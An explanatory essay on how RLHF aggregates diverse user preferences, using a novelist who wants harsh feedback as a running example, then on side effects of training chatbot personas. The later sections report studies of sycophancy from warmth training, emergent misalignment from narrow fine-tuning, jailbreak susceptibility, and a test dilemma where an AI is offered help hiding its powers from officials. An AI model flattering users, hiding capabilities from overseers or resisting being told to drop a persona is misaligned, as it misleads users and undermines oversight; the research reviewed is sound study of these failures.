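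*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Here the novelist's replies replace the colours. Three people rank gentle praise first, gentle criticism second and harsh criticism last. The other two rank gentle criticism first, harsh criticism second and praise last. Counting every pairwise win gives gentle criticism seven, praise six and harsh criticism two, so gentle criticism ranks first even though three of the five people prefer praise.

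This seems like a good result for the novelist, but it depends on which replies developers compare. If they leave out harsh criticism, praise beats gentle criticism by three votes to two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Models often write many versions of the same answer, and adding versions can change the fitted scores. Giving similar versions less weight fixes this, but developers then have to decide which replies count as similar.

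Borda count also favours replies that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. A critic might call the winners bland. Roasts are very divisive, so they will tend to do badly even when some users strongly prefer them.

The minority's preference can disappear from the training data if developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this. In the example, the majority of a large enough panel would almost always pick the gentle reply, so the data would look as if nobody wanted the harsh one.

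Averaging can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank replies by average value if people's valuations vary around that average in the same way for every reply. That uniformity is plausible for ordinary noise, such as raters misreading a sentence, but less so for harshness, because people probably disagree much more about insults than about polite corrections.

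Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the few students who need the grants.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a similar pattern in controlled preference data. The system served minority groups worse, and the problem began when developers fitted the reward model, before they trained the assistant on its scores. The study didn't test a deployed product.

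Pooling votes also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the example, the minority would gain almost nothing by exaggerating, since they already vote for the harsh reply 99.3% of the time. But if the majority voted for the gentle reply every time, instead of 73% of the time, the gentle reply's lead would grow from 0.35 to about 1.4.

### How much users can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion. This is the average value of the best possible assistant divided by the average value of the trained one, for the population of users that makes the ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means users could get as little as a third of what was possible.

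They assume that each user assigns every reply a value between 0 and 1 and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The bounds depend on s, which measures how closely votes follow those values. A user who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is 99.3% at s = 5.

The 80/20 example fits this setup if we divide its units by five. The majority values the gentle reply at 0.2 and the harsh one at 0, while the minority values the harsh reply at 1 and the gentle one at 0. Averaged over all users, the harsh reply is worth 0.20 and the gentle one 0.16, so choosing the gentle one gives a ratio of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25.

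It can get worse. If each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. The proof imagines that a small minority values one special reply at 1, while everyone else very slightly prefers any of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair of replies splits the votes evenly. The special reply is far better on average, but nothing in the votes identifies it.

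RLHF, the standard procedure, can do worse than this minimum. If developers don't limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting model, the worst case for RLHF lies between the minimum and its square, or between 2.5 and 6.4 at s = 5. Developers usually do set a limit, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with s.

In a version of their exponential example with s = 5, nearly every comparison sets the assistant's reply against a letter from a human editor. 95% of users value the letter at 1, plain comments at 0.2 and insults at 0. The other 5% value insults at 1 and everything else at 0. Insults then beat the letter in 5.6% of votes and plain comments beat it in 4.2%, so the reward model scores insults higher. If the assistant can almost never write anything like the letter, training pushes it towards insults, which users value at 0.05 on average, instead of plain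 comments, which they value at 0.19. A single reward model can therefore favour a small minority as well as ignore one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does fairly well by average value. Studying a version that limits how high or low scores can go, the paper finds that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and those the starting model writes, such as the editor's letter above. When the two match, the worst case grows only in proportion to s, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

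The two papers are compatible, because Gölz and colleagues built their exponential example on a large mismatch and left the matching case open. But "decent" is a claim about worst cases, and RLHF still chooses the wrong reply in the 80/20 example. The practical lesson for harshness is to check for mismatch, since a company might collect many votes on roasts that its starting model would hardly ever write, or very few on roasts that the model writes often.

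An assistant can also do well on average but serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the minimum distortion to groups that developers name in advance, such as users who have chosen a particular setting. Their method, GLHF, approaches this minimum for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite reply and the assistant is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

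In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that served everyone from the same mix. But GLHF needs information about which groups a user belongs to when it answers, and those groups have to be informative about what users prefer. Groups unrelated to whether users like harsh replies would presumably do little for those who do.

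The table compares the guarantees. B measures the mismatch between the distribution of compared replies and the distribution of the starting model's replies. It is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequencies in the two distributions.

| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | One vote per user, many possible replies | At least about s / 2 |
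| RLHF | No limit on drift | At least about s for large s, at most of order s² |
| RLHF | Limited drift, large mismatch | Can grow exponentially with s |
| RLHF with limited scores | Mismatch of at most B | About s × B in a typical case |
| RLHF with limited scores | No mismatch | Of order s |
| Nash learning | With or without limited drift | About s / 2 |
| GLHF | Groups known in advance | About s / 2 for every group |

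Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model. It looks for the assistant with the best chance of winning votes against its strongest rival. Its guarantee is the best possible, but the resulting assistant would still always write the gentle reply in the 80/20 example, because that reply wins most of the votes.

### Learning the average from better data

Since the fitted scores can put replies in the wrong order, Aouad and colleagues propose changing how developers fit them. Their sign estimator fits scores to match the winner of each comparison, regardless of how large the lead is. They prove that, given enough votes, this ranks replies by average value if tastes are symmetric. Symmetry means, for example, that for every person who likes a reply 3 units more than average, another must like it 3 units less.

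When tastes are symmetric, strong feelings on the two sides cancel out, so the majority's choice is also the better one on average. If values are a weighted sum of a reply's features, the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of votes. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, whose tastes were not required to be symmetric, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method.

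Aouad and colleagues' estimator wouldn't help in the 80/20 example. On average, people value the gentle reply 0.2 units less than the harsh one, which puts the majority 1.2 units above the average and the minority 4.8 units below it. This distribution isn't symmetric, and the gentle reply still wins most votes. The paper introduces the problem with a similar example, in which 70% mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, and the estimator would get that example wrong too. It might work well if a taste for harshness follows a bell curve, but not if a few people love roasts and everybody else mildly dislikes them.

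Another option is to record how long people take to vote. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which people gather evidence until they are sure enough to choose, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. In the 80/20 example, the minority would decide in less than half the time the majority takes, on average. The researchers prove that choices and times together can reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous person votes only once. With enough data, the distortion falls to 1.

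The proof assumes that everybody needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, which amounts to assuming that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. An impulsive voter, who needs less evidence, would look like a passionate one. On real choices between money now and more money later, the method's estimates matched the target slightly better than the standard method's did, with a similarity of about 0.998 out of 1 compared with 0.994. But reading two critiques of a chapter takes much longer than comparing two sums of money, and a one-line insult takes less time to read than a page of gentle advice.

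Collecting two votes from each person may be simpler. If everyone preferred the gentle reply by 0.35 units, it would win the same 58.6% of votes as in the 80/20 example, so developers couldn't distinguish the two populations using one vote per person. If each person instead voted on two similar pairs, and chance affected the two votes independently, about 26% of people in the 80/20 population would pick the harsh reply both times, compared with 17% in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two votes per person are enough to work out the whole mix of tastes. Developers would have to record which votes came from the same person, but not who that person was.

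### Changing what one model aims for

Even if developers knew everyone's preferences, they might not want to maximise the average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead proposes fitting a reward model for each group of users, then training one assistant to make the lowest group score as high as possible.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows why a max-min objective can protect a minority. If each user in a minority loses some value and every other user gains the same amount, the average rises, so training on the average favours the change. A max-min objective rules it out if the losers were already the worst off. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing whose votes to collect, with a method that lets developers move gradually from maximising the average towards protecting the worst off.

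However, max-min training has to compare scores between groups, and votes can only be used to estimate the gaps between scores within each group, not the group's zero point. The table shows how often a max-min assistant would be harsh in the 80/20 example, depending on which reply counts as zero for each user.

| Reply that counts as zero | Share of harsh replies |
|---|---|
| The gentle one | 0% |
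| The one the user likes less | 17% |
| The one the user likes more | 83% |
| The harsh one | 100% |

Developers can't determine from the votes which row to use. In the middle two rows, the assistant picks its manner at random, so a novelist who had never asked for harshness would sometimes get it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that if the worst-off group is also small, its reward model has few votes to learn from. The paper's remedy relies on what groups have in common, so it may help less with a taste the groups don't share.

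Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation the text explained, and got 0.89 for the helpfulness votes, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that one version of the model detected the conflict without the conflict being labeled in the data.

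They then scored each reply by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious model. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recommend similar caution, but to stop assistants from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

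Caution is useful when users disagree about dangerous instructions, but it could make things worse for people who like harshness. If users mostly agree about gentle replies and disagree about harsh ones, harsh replies will have wide ranges and the cautious assistant will avoid them. When the range is wide, it might be better for the assistant to ask the novelist how blunt she wants it to be.

Developers could also choose a voting rule openly, instead of getting Borda count by default. Nash learning amounts to a rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses at random among several replies when majority preferences form a cycle, such as praise over criticism, criticism over jokes and jokes over praise. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers picking a user at random and following their preferences. This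 removes the incentive to exaggerate, and in the example it would produce harsh replies 20% of the time. The average value would be −0.16, barely better than always being gentle.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average value while limiting the harm to any person or group, again assuming that values are a weighted sum of features. In the example, developers could cap the majority's average loss at a quarter of a unit, which would allow harsh replies up to a quarter of the time. This would at least make the compromise explicit. But all these methods give the same mix of replies to people who want opposite things, so none can come close to the 0.8 that users would get by choosing for themselves.

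### When a minority taste should lose

If we go only by average value, the harsh reply should win in the 80/20 example, because one user in five likes it much more, even though the other four like it less. That conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure of 5 units, since the two replies tie at 4 units and the gentle one is better below that. If developers started counting strength of feeling, users would also have a reason to overstate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

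These calculations also treat how strongly people prefer a response as a measure of how much it benefits them, which would be wrong for a novelist who wants the assistant to agree that she can't write.

In a private conversation, though, an assistant can usually satisfy a minority taste without overriding the majority's. The novelist's roast doesn't affect other users if only she receives it. Tastes conflict when several people share one reply, as in a group chat, or when the assistant can't tell who wants what. In the second case, users can say what they want. If more than 20% of the minority ask for harshness, an assistant that is gentle unless asked to be harsh does better than one that is always harsh.

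But the same arithmetic doesn't favour a gentle default over a harsh one that users can turn off. If the two groups are equally likely to ask for what they want, the harsh default does at least as well. The best argument for a gentle default is that harshness may badly hurt some people who didn't ask for it. Pooled votes can hide a strong need for gentleness as easily as a strong taste for harshness. Suppose one user in fifty, all from the majority, would lose 20 units instead of 1. The gentle reply would then be better by 0.18 units on average, but its share of the votes would rise only from 58.6% to 59.2%.

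## Learning each user's taste

To give each user in the 80/20 example the reply they prefer, an assistant needs to know something about them. Users can supply this information themselves, or developers can infer it from past choices. Inference has improved predictions of real people's votes, but researchers have mostly tested it on tastes such as length, formality and honesty, not harshness. A few votes can suggest that someone likes harsh replies, but that person may have been joking or in a bad mood.

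### From a setting to a personal reward model

The simplest method is to let the novelist give an instruction ("be blunt about my drafts") or choose a setting, so developers don't have to learn anything else about the novelist.

An assistant with a memory can spare users from repeating their preferences. It stores notes such as "likes direct feedback on fiction" and adds them to later requests, though a note may be a guess based on something the user said once. Developers could also store users' past choices and have the assistant infer their taste from them, but this is difficult. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by a simulated user and asked which of two new replies that user would prefer. Both did about as well as chance. Those models date from 2024, and the simulated users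 had odd tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, so a current model might do better with a more recognisable trait such as rudeness. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a particular user, the best model scored below 76% in every domain.

Another option is to sort users into groups that vote alike and fit a reward model to each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) did this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. One model for everybody predicted 52.1% of choices, and separate models for two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are barely better than chance. Two groups also capture only the biggest difference between people. If users disagree mostly about length, the people who like harshness will be spread across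 both groups.

A separate reward model for each person would avoid this problem, but hardly anyone casts enough votes to train one. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which users share most of the model and only a small part is specific to each user.

### Features and weights

Most of these models have the same form:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

x is the request, y is the reply, and φ is a list of numbers describing the reply's features, which is the same for every user. w_u lists how much user u values each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, which gives the reply's score. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability.

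Suppose φ has only two features, harshness and challenge, and each is either 0 or 1. One novelist wants to fix her book and somewhat dislikes rudeness, so her weights are −1 for harshness and 2 for challenge. Another wants a laugh and finds criticism dull, so his weights are 2 for harshness and −1 for challenge.

| Reply | Harshness | Challenge | Score for the novelist who wants corrections | Score for the novelist who wants a laugh |
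|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle praise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle criticism | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Harsh criticism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insults | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Both novelists score harsh criticism one point above gentle praise, so each would choose it 73% of the time. A developer who offered them only those two replies could never tell the novelists apart. Offering harsh criticism and gentle criticism would distinguish them quickly, because the first novelist would pick the harsh criticism 27% of the time and the second 88%.

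Developers usually let training find the features that best explain the votes, so a learned feature might blend harshness with challenge or with brevity.

### How the methods learn a taste

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called VPL. An encoder network takes a few of a user's choices and produces a range of likely codes for that user's taste. The reward model then scores each reply using the text and a code from that range. Training favours codes that help predict the user's other choices and penalises ranges that stray far from a common starting point. VPL is more flexible than a weighted sum because the code can change the scores in any way.

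Low-rank methods use the weighted sum directly. They are called low-rank because they assume that a few features can explain the large table of every user's score for every reply. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the features and weights together from existing users' votes, then freezes the features and fits only the weights for each new user. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, which makes each user a blend of a few typical users. The model therefore can't represent someone who likes harshness more than any of those typical users do.

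*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) presents a similar method, PReF, which allows negative weights. Each question shows a new user the pair of replies for which her preference is most uncertain given her earlier answers. For the novelist, that might be a harsh critique and a gentle one. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

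Barreto and colleagues use the same weighted sum and call its components reward features. After ten choices from each of 500 simulated new users, their model predicted about 70% of further choices. They also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without data on who cast each vote. This did no better than the ordinary model alone. Developers therefore probably can't add a taste for harshness to an existing reward model. They need to train the model on data that shows which votes came from the same person.

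Barreto and colleagues also prove that a fixed number of raters limits what can be guaranteed, no matter how many votes each rater casts. Recruiting more raters removes that limit.

Once a system has a user's weights, it can write several replies and keep the one that scores highest under those weights. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead trains the assistant to behave differently depending on the user's inferred taste.

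The table shows how often VPL and LoRe predicted which reply a user would choose.

| Method | Whose choices | One reward model for everybody | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Two simulated users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL | Four simulated users | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 1,286 people from the PRISM dataset | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| LoRe | 40 people comparing summaries | 63.7% | 66.5% |

The design of the test explains much of VPL's 25-point gain. One simulated user cared about helpfulness and the other about honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so a single model could do little better than chance. LoRe's gain of 8.5 points on PRISM is more informative because the data came from real people. LoRe did just as well on people whose votes weren't used to train the features. VPL scored 61.4% on PRISM, slightly worse than the single model.

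These gains don't always replicate. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, Bose and colleagues found that LoRe beat a single reward model by roughly three to seven points. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reran VPL, LoRe and PReF on the same dataset, and the single model beat all three overall. This may be because Bose and colleagues trained only a thin layer on top of a frozen model, while Lee and colleagues retrained a whole small model, which may have given the single reward model more room to improve. Lee and colleagues' own method, which describes each taste as a range instead of a point, did beat the single model.

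A system that predicts votes well may still write replies that people don't like. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices so that PReF could learn their weights. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred a tailored reply to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. This is good evidence that the volunteers liked the tailored replies, but not that they would use or benefit from them.

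### Guessing a taste from three choices

Suppose developers know the proportions in the 80/20 population but not which group the novelist belongs to. Before she votes, she has a 20% chance of being in the minority, or odds of one to four. People in the minority pick the harsh reply 99.3% of the time and people in the majority 26.9%, so each time she picks it, the odds that she is in the minority grow by a factor of 0.993 / 0.269, or about 3.7.

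| Harsh replies chosen in a row | Odds of being in the minority | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 3 | 12.6 | 93% |

Out of 1,000 users, about 212 would pick the harsh reply three times, and 16 of them would belong to the majority. A gentle choice is much stronger evidence than a harsh one, because the minority almost never picks the gentle reply. If the novelist picked it on her fourth vote, the probability that she belongs to the minority would fall from 93% to 10%.

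The calculation goes wrong if she asked for a roast each time, because nearly everyone who requests a roast will prefer the reply that delivers it. If people in the majority pick the harsh reply 95% of the time after such a request, three harsh choices should raise the probability only from 20% to 22%, rather than to the 93% that a system would calculate if it ignored the requests.

Harsh choices made on one evening are weaker evidence of a user's taste than the same number spread over several evenings, because a single bad mood may explain them all. Suppose people in the majority have one bad evening in ten, when they pick every harsh reply, perhaps because they want someone to agree that their work is worthless. Three harsh choices on the same evening then justify a 68% probability that the user generally prefers harsh replies, and further choices that evening can never raise it above about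 71%. Three harsh choices on three separate evenings would justify 86%.

VPL is fairly robust to random mistakes. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of users' answers, it still beat a single reward model, and when they flipped half, the two did about equally well. But jokes and bad moods all push towards harshness, so they don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do. Treating a taste as a range doesn't solve this either. The formula that Lee and colleagues use to combine votes always narrows the range as votes accumulate, so ten votes from one bad evening would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

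Developers could reduce both errors by recording the request and the date with each vote. Because φ depends on the request as well as the reply, a model with enough data could learn separate features for harshness in a roast and harshness in feedback on a draft.

### When users differ enough

A system has to learn the features as well as the weights, and whether it can depends on the mix of users. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves when a system can learn both efficiently. Kang measures efficiency by regret, the total value users lose over all interactions when the system's top-ranked reply isn't the best one for them.

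If users are diverse enough, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate will keep total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they aren't, every learner in a broad class has a worst case in which regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

Users are "diverse enough" if their weights, taken together, cover every direction in the features that could change which reply is best for one of them. This is guaranteed if every combination of features matters to at least one user or, in matrix terms, if the average of w_u w_uᵀ over all users has full rank. Diversity in this sense doesn't directly depend on age or nationality.

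Suppose every user disliked harshness and challenge equally. Their votes would depend only on the total of the two, so the system might never learn to tell a rude reply from a demanding one. This wouldn't matter to those users, but the system would need that distinction to serve a new user who wanted challenge without rudeness.

The theorem is partly good news for people with rare tastes. A reward model can learn a feature that few people like, because votes from people who dislike it are informative too. For example, votes against rude replies can teach the model to recognize rudeness. To fit someone who enjoys rudeness, the model then only needs to give that feature a weight of the opposite sign.

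A rare taste is harder to learn when it concerns something that everyone else ignores. People who love roasts may care whether an insult is clever, while everyone else rejects clever and clumsy insults alike. The system can then learn what makes a roast good only from the roast lovers' votes. A small group can still satisfy Kang's condition, but the guarantee weakens as the group shrinks. If mistakes about roasts affect nobody else, the formula for the upper bound on regret implies that halving the group's share could roughly quadruple the bound. A real system might do much better than the bound.

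The proof also assumes a fixed set of users, scores that are weighted sums, and a clear gap between each user's best reply and the next best. People whose tastes change with their mood don't fit these assumptions. Kang's online simulations used ten artificial users. In one simulation, regret stopped rising after about 103,000 of 400,000 rounds.

### Datasets that record who voted

The PRISM dataset links the stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their votes in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. That is only five or six conversations per person. When Bose and colleagues set aside half of each person's data for testing, they had fewer than four examples per person left to learn from.

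PRISM probably contains few harsh replies, because most assistants rarely insult people who haven't asked for it. If 1% of its conversations offered a choice between a harsh reply and a gentle one, there would be about 80 such conversations. If a fifth of the participants liked harshness, about 16 of the 80 would involve one of them. Most of those people would have made the choice only once, so developers couldn't make even the three-choice inference. For a taste shared by 2% of people, the dataset would contain only one or two relevant conversations.

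PReF learns its features from different people's judgements of the same replies, which PRISM also wasn't designed to collect. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models simulate the participants, which gave them 50 judgements per prompt. This may work for a taste such as brevity, but a language model simulating someone who likes harsh replies could easily reproduce a stereotype of that person.

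The Community Alignment dataset also records who voted, and it may be a better place to look for people who like challenge, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its raters barely favoured agreeable replies. But someone who often picked the less agreeable reply may simply have liked polite disagreement.

Neither set of results shows that there are enough harsh replies to learn from. Researchers could first label the replies in both datasets for harshness and, separately, for challenge, then count how many people chose between harsh and gentle versions more than once. If too few did, the researchers could show new participants pairs like the novelist's four replies on several different days and record whether each person had asked for a joke.

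### Asking or inferring

Shenfeld and colleagues compared inferred preferences with stated ones. PRISM's participants wrote instructions describing how they wanted an assistant to behave, and replies that followed those instructions beat untailored replies 61.9% of the time. PReF's replies won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, language models judged these comparisons, and PReF had learned from similar simulated judgements, which may have given it an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

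Inference is most useful for tastes that people can't describe, such as a liking for a certain rhythm, and less useful for a wish for bluntness, which is easy to put into words. Votes can also contradict a sincere request. If the novelist asks for demanding feedback but votes for easy lessons, a system that gives more weight to her votes than her words will override her request. Interpreting her request correctly doesn't settle whether to grant it.

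Stating a preference is usually better for privacy than having it inferred, because the novelist reveals only one sentence, which she chose to write. Inferring it requires a history of her choices, and even if the result is just a few numbers, they could reveal that she tends to prefer replies that call her worthless. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests anonymising data, storing less of it and limiting how long systems keep personal signals. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL so that each client, such as a user's device, estimates its code from its own votes. This can keep the votes off a central server, but the assistant still needs the inferred taste to act on it.

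Mistakes are also easier to correct when the user has stated the preference. The novelist can delete an instruction she regrets, but if the assistant starts sneering because of votes she cast weeks ago, she may not know why or how to stop it. *One Adapts to Any* also warns that a reward model trained only on someone's past feedback can amplify extreme preferences. The assistant's replies may also influence the votes it learns from next.

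The more harm a mistake would do, the surer a system should be before it turns harsh. In the 80/20 example, harshness was worth the risk even with a complete stranger. But if unwanted harshness does 20 units of harm that people's votes don't reflect, and wanted harshness does only 5 units of good, the system should be harsh only when it is more than 80% sure the user wants it. After three harsh choices, the probability seems high enough at 93%, but it is only 22% if the choices came from joke requests and 68% if they might all reflect one bad evening. After the third choice, it would be safer for the assistant to ask the novelist whether she wants the same bluntness about her drafts.

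## What training a harsh manner does to other behaviour

Developers can get an assistant to write harsh replies well by instructing it or training it, but training tends to change more than its manner. Models trained to be warm made more factual errors. A model trained to swear sometimes insulted its users, although its training text contained no such insults. Judges rated a model trained to be sarcastic as more malicious, though they may have missed the irony. None of these studies trained a model to insult people while keeping its advice the same, so the side effects of harshness itself are still mostly a guess.

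### Prompting a persona and training one

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. A developer can prompt a persona by describing it in that text, usually in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. Deleting the description restores the assistant's original behaviour. A developer can instead train a persona by changing the weights until the model behaves that way without being told. This is a kind of fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a fairly small set of examples. Developers often put the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can remove later.

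In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for training personas and used it to give three small models 11 characters each, including a sarcastic one. They first wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for the humorous one. A larger model then answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered them normally. Direct preference optimisation trained the small model to favour the in-character answer every time, without human raters. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

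The sarcastic persona could be harsh and still refuse harmful requests and dispute false claims. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic version of Llama 3.1 8B refused and suggested that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. When a user said that vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money, it mocked the user's research and pointed out that doctors generally get paid either way.

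Trained personas were also harder to turn off. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then had a classifier guess the persona from each reply. Models that had only been prompted into a persona often went back to being an ordinary helpful assistant, while trained models were more likely to stay in character. That may be good in a cheerful tutor, but it is less appealing in a sneering editor when the novelist has asked it to stop.

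The paper reports little or no effect on general ability, but it tested only three personas, and the sarcastic one wasn't among them. Even the kindly personas had mixed results. On a test of common falsehoods, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on a "loving" constitution, while Llama's barely changed and Gemma 3 4B's improved slightly.

### Sarcasm and malice

An anonymous draft, *Side Effects of Character Training*, tested what else changed in the 11 Qwen models. Language models compared one another's answers to moral dilemmas and judged which fitted a given constitution better. On the constitution for a "misaligned" assistant, which secretly enjoys causing harm, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original Qwen, more than the model trained on that constitution, which scored 115 points above it. On average, training a model on a constitution raised its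 score on that constitution by 156 points.

This result is alarming only if the judges recognised the sarcasm, and they may not have. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a city's traffic is offered help in hiding its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model began its reply with "Oh yes!" and then called the AI "an autonomous traffic dictator". The reply was plainly mocking the plan, but a judge that took the first two words literally would have marked it as malicious. The draft also acknowledges that models trained to be misaligned may be poor judges.

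The link disappeared when the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in a prompt instead of training on it. This could mean that prompting is safer, or that prompted sarcasm is more exaggerated and therefore easier to recognise, since the judges described it as an obvious performance.

A harsh manner and harmful behaviour could plausibly be linked through the characters a model learns. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training on harmful examples could shift the assistant towards "dark" characters, which it lists as including sarcastic, malicious and subversive ones. If sarcasm and malice often occur together in the text a model learned from, training it to show one could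 also make it show some of the other.

However, some side effects may come from training any persona. In the anonymous draft, every constitution except the one about goodness, including the loving one, lowered the model's goodness score. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on three kinds of constitution raised the share of subtly misaligned answers to between 15.0% and 40.5%, compared with 1.0% for an ordinary model, though it found no egregious misalignment. A fair test of harshness would therefore compare a model trained to be harsh with both the original model and one trained to be gentle.

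### Warm and cold training

The best evidence that tone can affect content comes from training models to be warmer, not harsher. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies warmer without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

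| Situation | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| User looks up to the model | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. But all except one small model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

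To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the warm models' errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

This is encouraging for people who want plain criticism, but "cold" meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral, not insulting. A cold reply might say "The fire starts on page nineteen. Move it to page one" without adding that the writer has no talent, as a harsh one might. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth reduces accuracy because people often avoid contradicting those they want to be kind to, and models learn the two habits together. By the same reasoning, training a model to be contemptuous might also teach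 it whatever usually accompanies contempt in human writing, such as exaggeration or unfair dismissal. The results for the cold models don't show whether this happens, because nobody trained those models to be contemptuous.

The details of the training data matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful answers. Cheung and Yang tried to prevent this by training on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users. The effects of training a harsh assistant might similarly depend on whether the users in its training examples had asked for a roast or were simply being bullied.

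### Training on swearing

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in other areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice had a similar effect, while training on good advice about the same subjects didn't. The training content was harmful in both studies, so neither shows what happens when only the manner is unpleasant.

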